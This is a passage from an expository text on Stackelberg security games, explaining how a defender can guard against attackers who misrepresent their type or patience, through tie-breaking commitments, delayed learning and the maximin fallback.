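The defender can remove the attacker's incentive to lie by deciding in advance how it will use what it learns. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher of one of two equally likely types. Type A gains 3 from poaching in area 1 and 1/3 from poaching in area 2, while type B gains 1 from either. A poacher of either type who meets the ranger loses 1. The ranger gets 1 for stopping a poacher in area 1, 0.99 for stopping one in area 2, and −1 for missing one.

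Against a known type A, the ranger patrols area 1 three quarters of the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. Against a known type B, the ranger splits patrols evenly and expects 0. A type A poacher gets 0 if it behaves honestly. If it poses as type B, it faces the even split and gets 1 from poaching in area 1. The ranger then expects 0 against either type.

The ranger can remedy this by breaking a tie. Under the even split, a real type B doesn't care which area it chooses, so the ranger can make it choose area 2 by patrolling area 1 very slightly more often. This lowers the ranger's payoff against type B from 0 to −0.005. But a type A poacher who wants to keep up the pretence must now also go to area 2, where it expects −1/3, so it prefers to be honest. The ranger's average expected payoff is 0.2475. The ranger gains here by breaking the tie against itself, although the usual convention breaks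 ties in the defender's favour.

A set of commitments like this, one for each type the defender might identify, can always do at least as well as the best single policy against all types. Finding the best set, even approximately, is NP-hard in general games, but Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for security games with a finite list of types. In their random games, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little unless the list included a type whose payoffs were exactly opposed to the defender's, in which case the loss was large. An attacker gains from lying only if there is a useful type to imitate, so a defender who can credibly rule out some types has less to fear from deception.

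All of this assumes that the attacker keeps behaving like the same type after the defender commits. A type A poacher could pose as type B until the patrols settle into an even split, then go to area 1. The ranger has to keep watching and be ready to switch back.

A patient attacker may mislead the defender now to change its later strategy, and the defender can also protect itself against this by learning slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris et al., 2022) has the defender wait D rounds before using anything it observes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker's discount factor is γ, the attacker gains at most γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + ⋯ = γᴰ/(1 − γ) from misleading the defender. It will therefore never sacrifice more than that in the current round.

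Waiting 44 rounds brings this limit below 0.1 for an attacker with γ = 0.9, but an attacker with γ = 0.99 requires 688 rounds. No delay is enough against an attacker who does not discount. The defender also has to learn from responses that are slightly wrong near the indifference points it is trying to locate. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues solve this with an algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ). A defender who does not know γ can run several copies of the algorithm with different delays, but its regret will be larger.

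These guarantees cover repeated one-shot games, in which only the defender's learning connects one round to the next. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) studies a setting closer to Markov games, in which the attacker plans misleading attacks over several time steps.

In a Markov game the attacker can also lie about its patience. In Jean-Marie's game with both discount factors at 0.9, an attacker who wants to seem impatient leaves the favoured state, lets the defender expel it back, and leaves again. The attacker loses 0.8 on each two-period round trip, discounted to the start of the trip. If the defender concludes that the threat is useless and stops expelling, the attacker can collect 1 in every later period, for a discounted total of 10.

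The attacker gains from the pretence if the defender gives up after five round trips or fewer, but not if it holds out for six. This defender loses nothing by holding out, because it values expelling the attacker and watching it leave equally. Slow learning therefore works here too, although the required delay depends on the attacker's true patience, which the defender is trying to find out.

### Falling back on the zero-sum guarantee

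A defender who trusts none of its information about the attacker can fall back on the zero-sum guarantee from the third section, which also holds against careless and dishonest attackers. Of all the remedies, this one carries over to Markov games most completely.

The maximin strategy can give up much of the payoff the defender could get by commitment. In the two-by-two game it secures 1, compared with 2.5 from the best commitment. In Jean-Marie's game it secures 0 instead of 10, because an attacker who wanted to hurt the defender would leave every time. In the server game of the fourth section it secures 0, while a credible threat would earn 40. The defender gives up little only in games that are already close to zero-sum, such as the boat patrol.

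In one-shot games the guarantee also limits how much a consistent liar can achieve. Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower who sticks to its false payoffs cannot push the leader below its maximin payoff, so trying to learn can leave the leader worse off than playing maximin only during the learning itself. A follower who stops acting on its false payoffs can do more damage. In the two-by-two game it could play R until the leader settled on 50/50 and then switch to L, leaving the leader with 0.5, half of what the maximin strategy guarantees.
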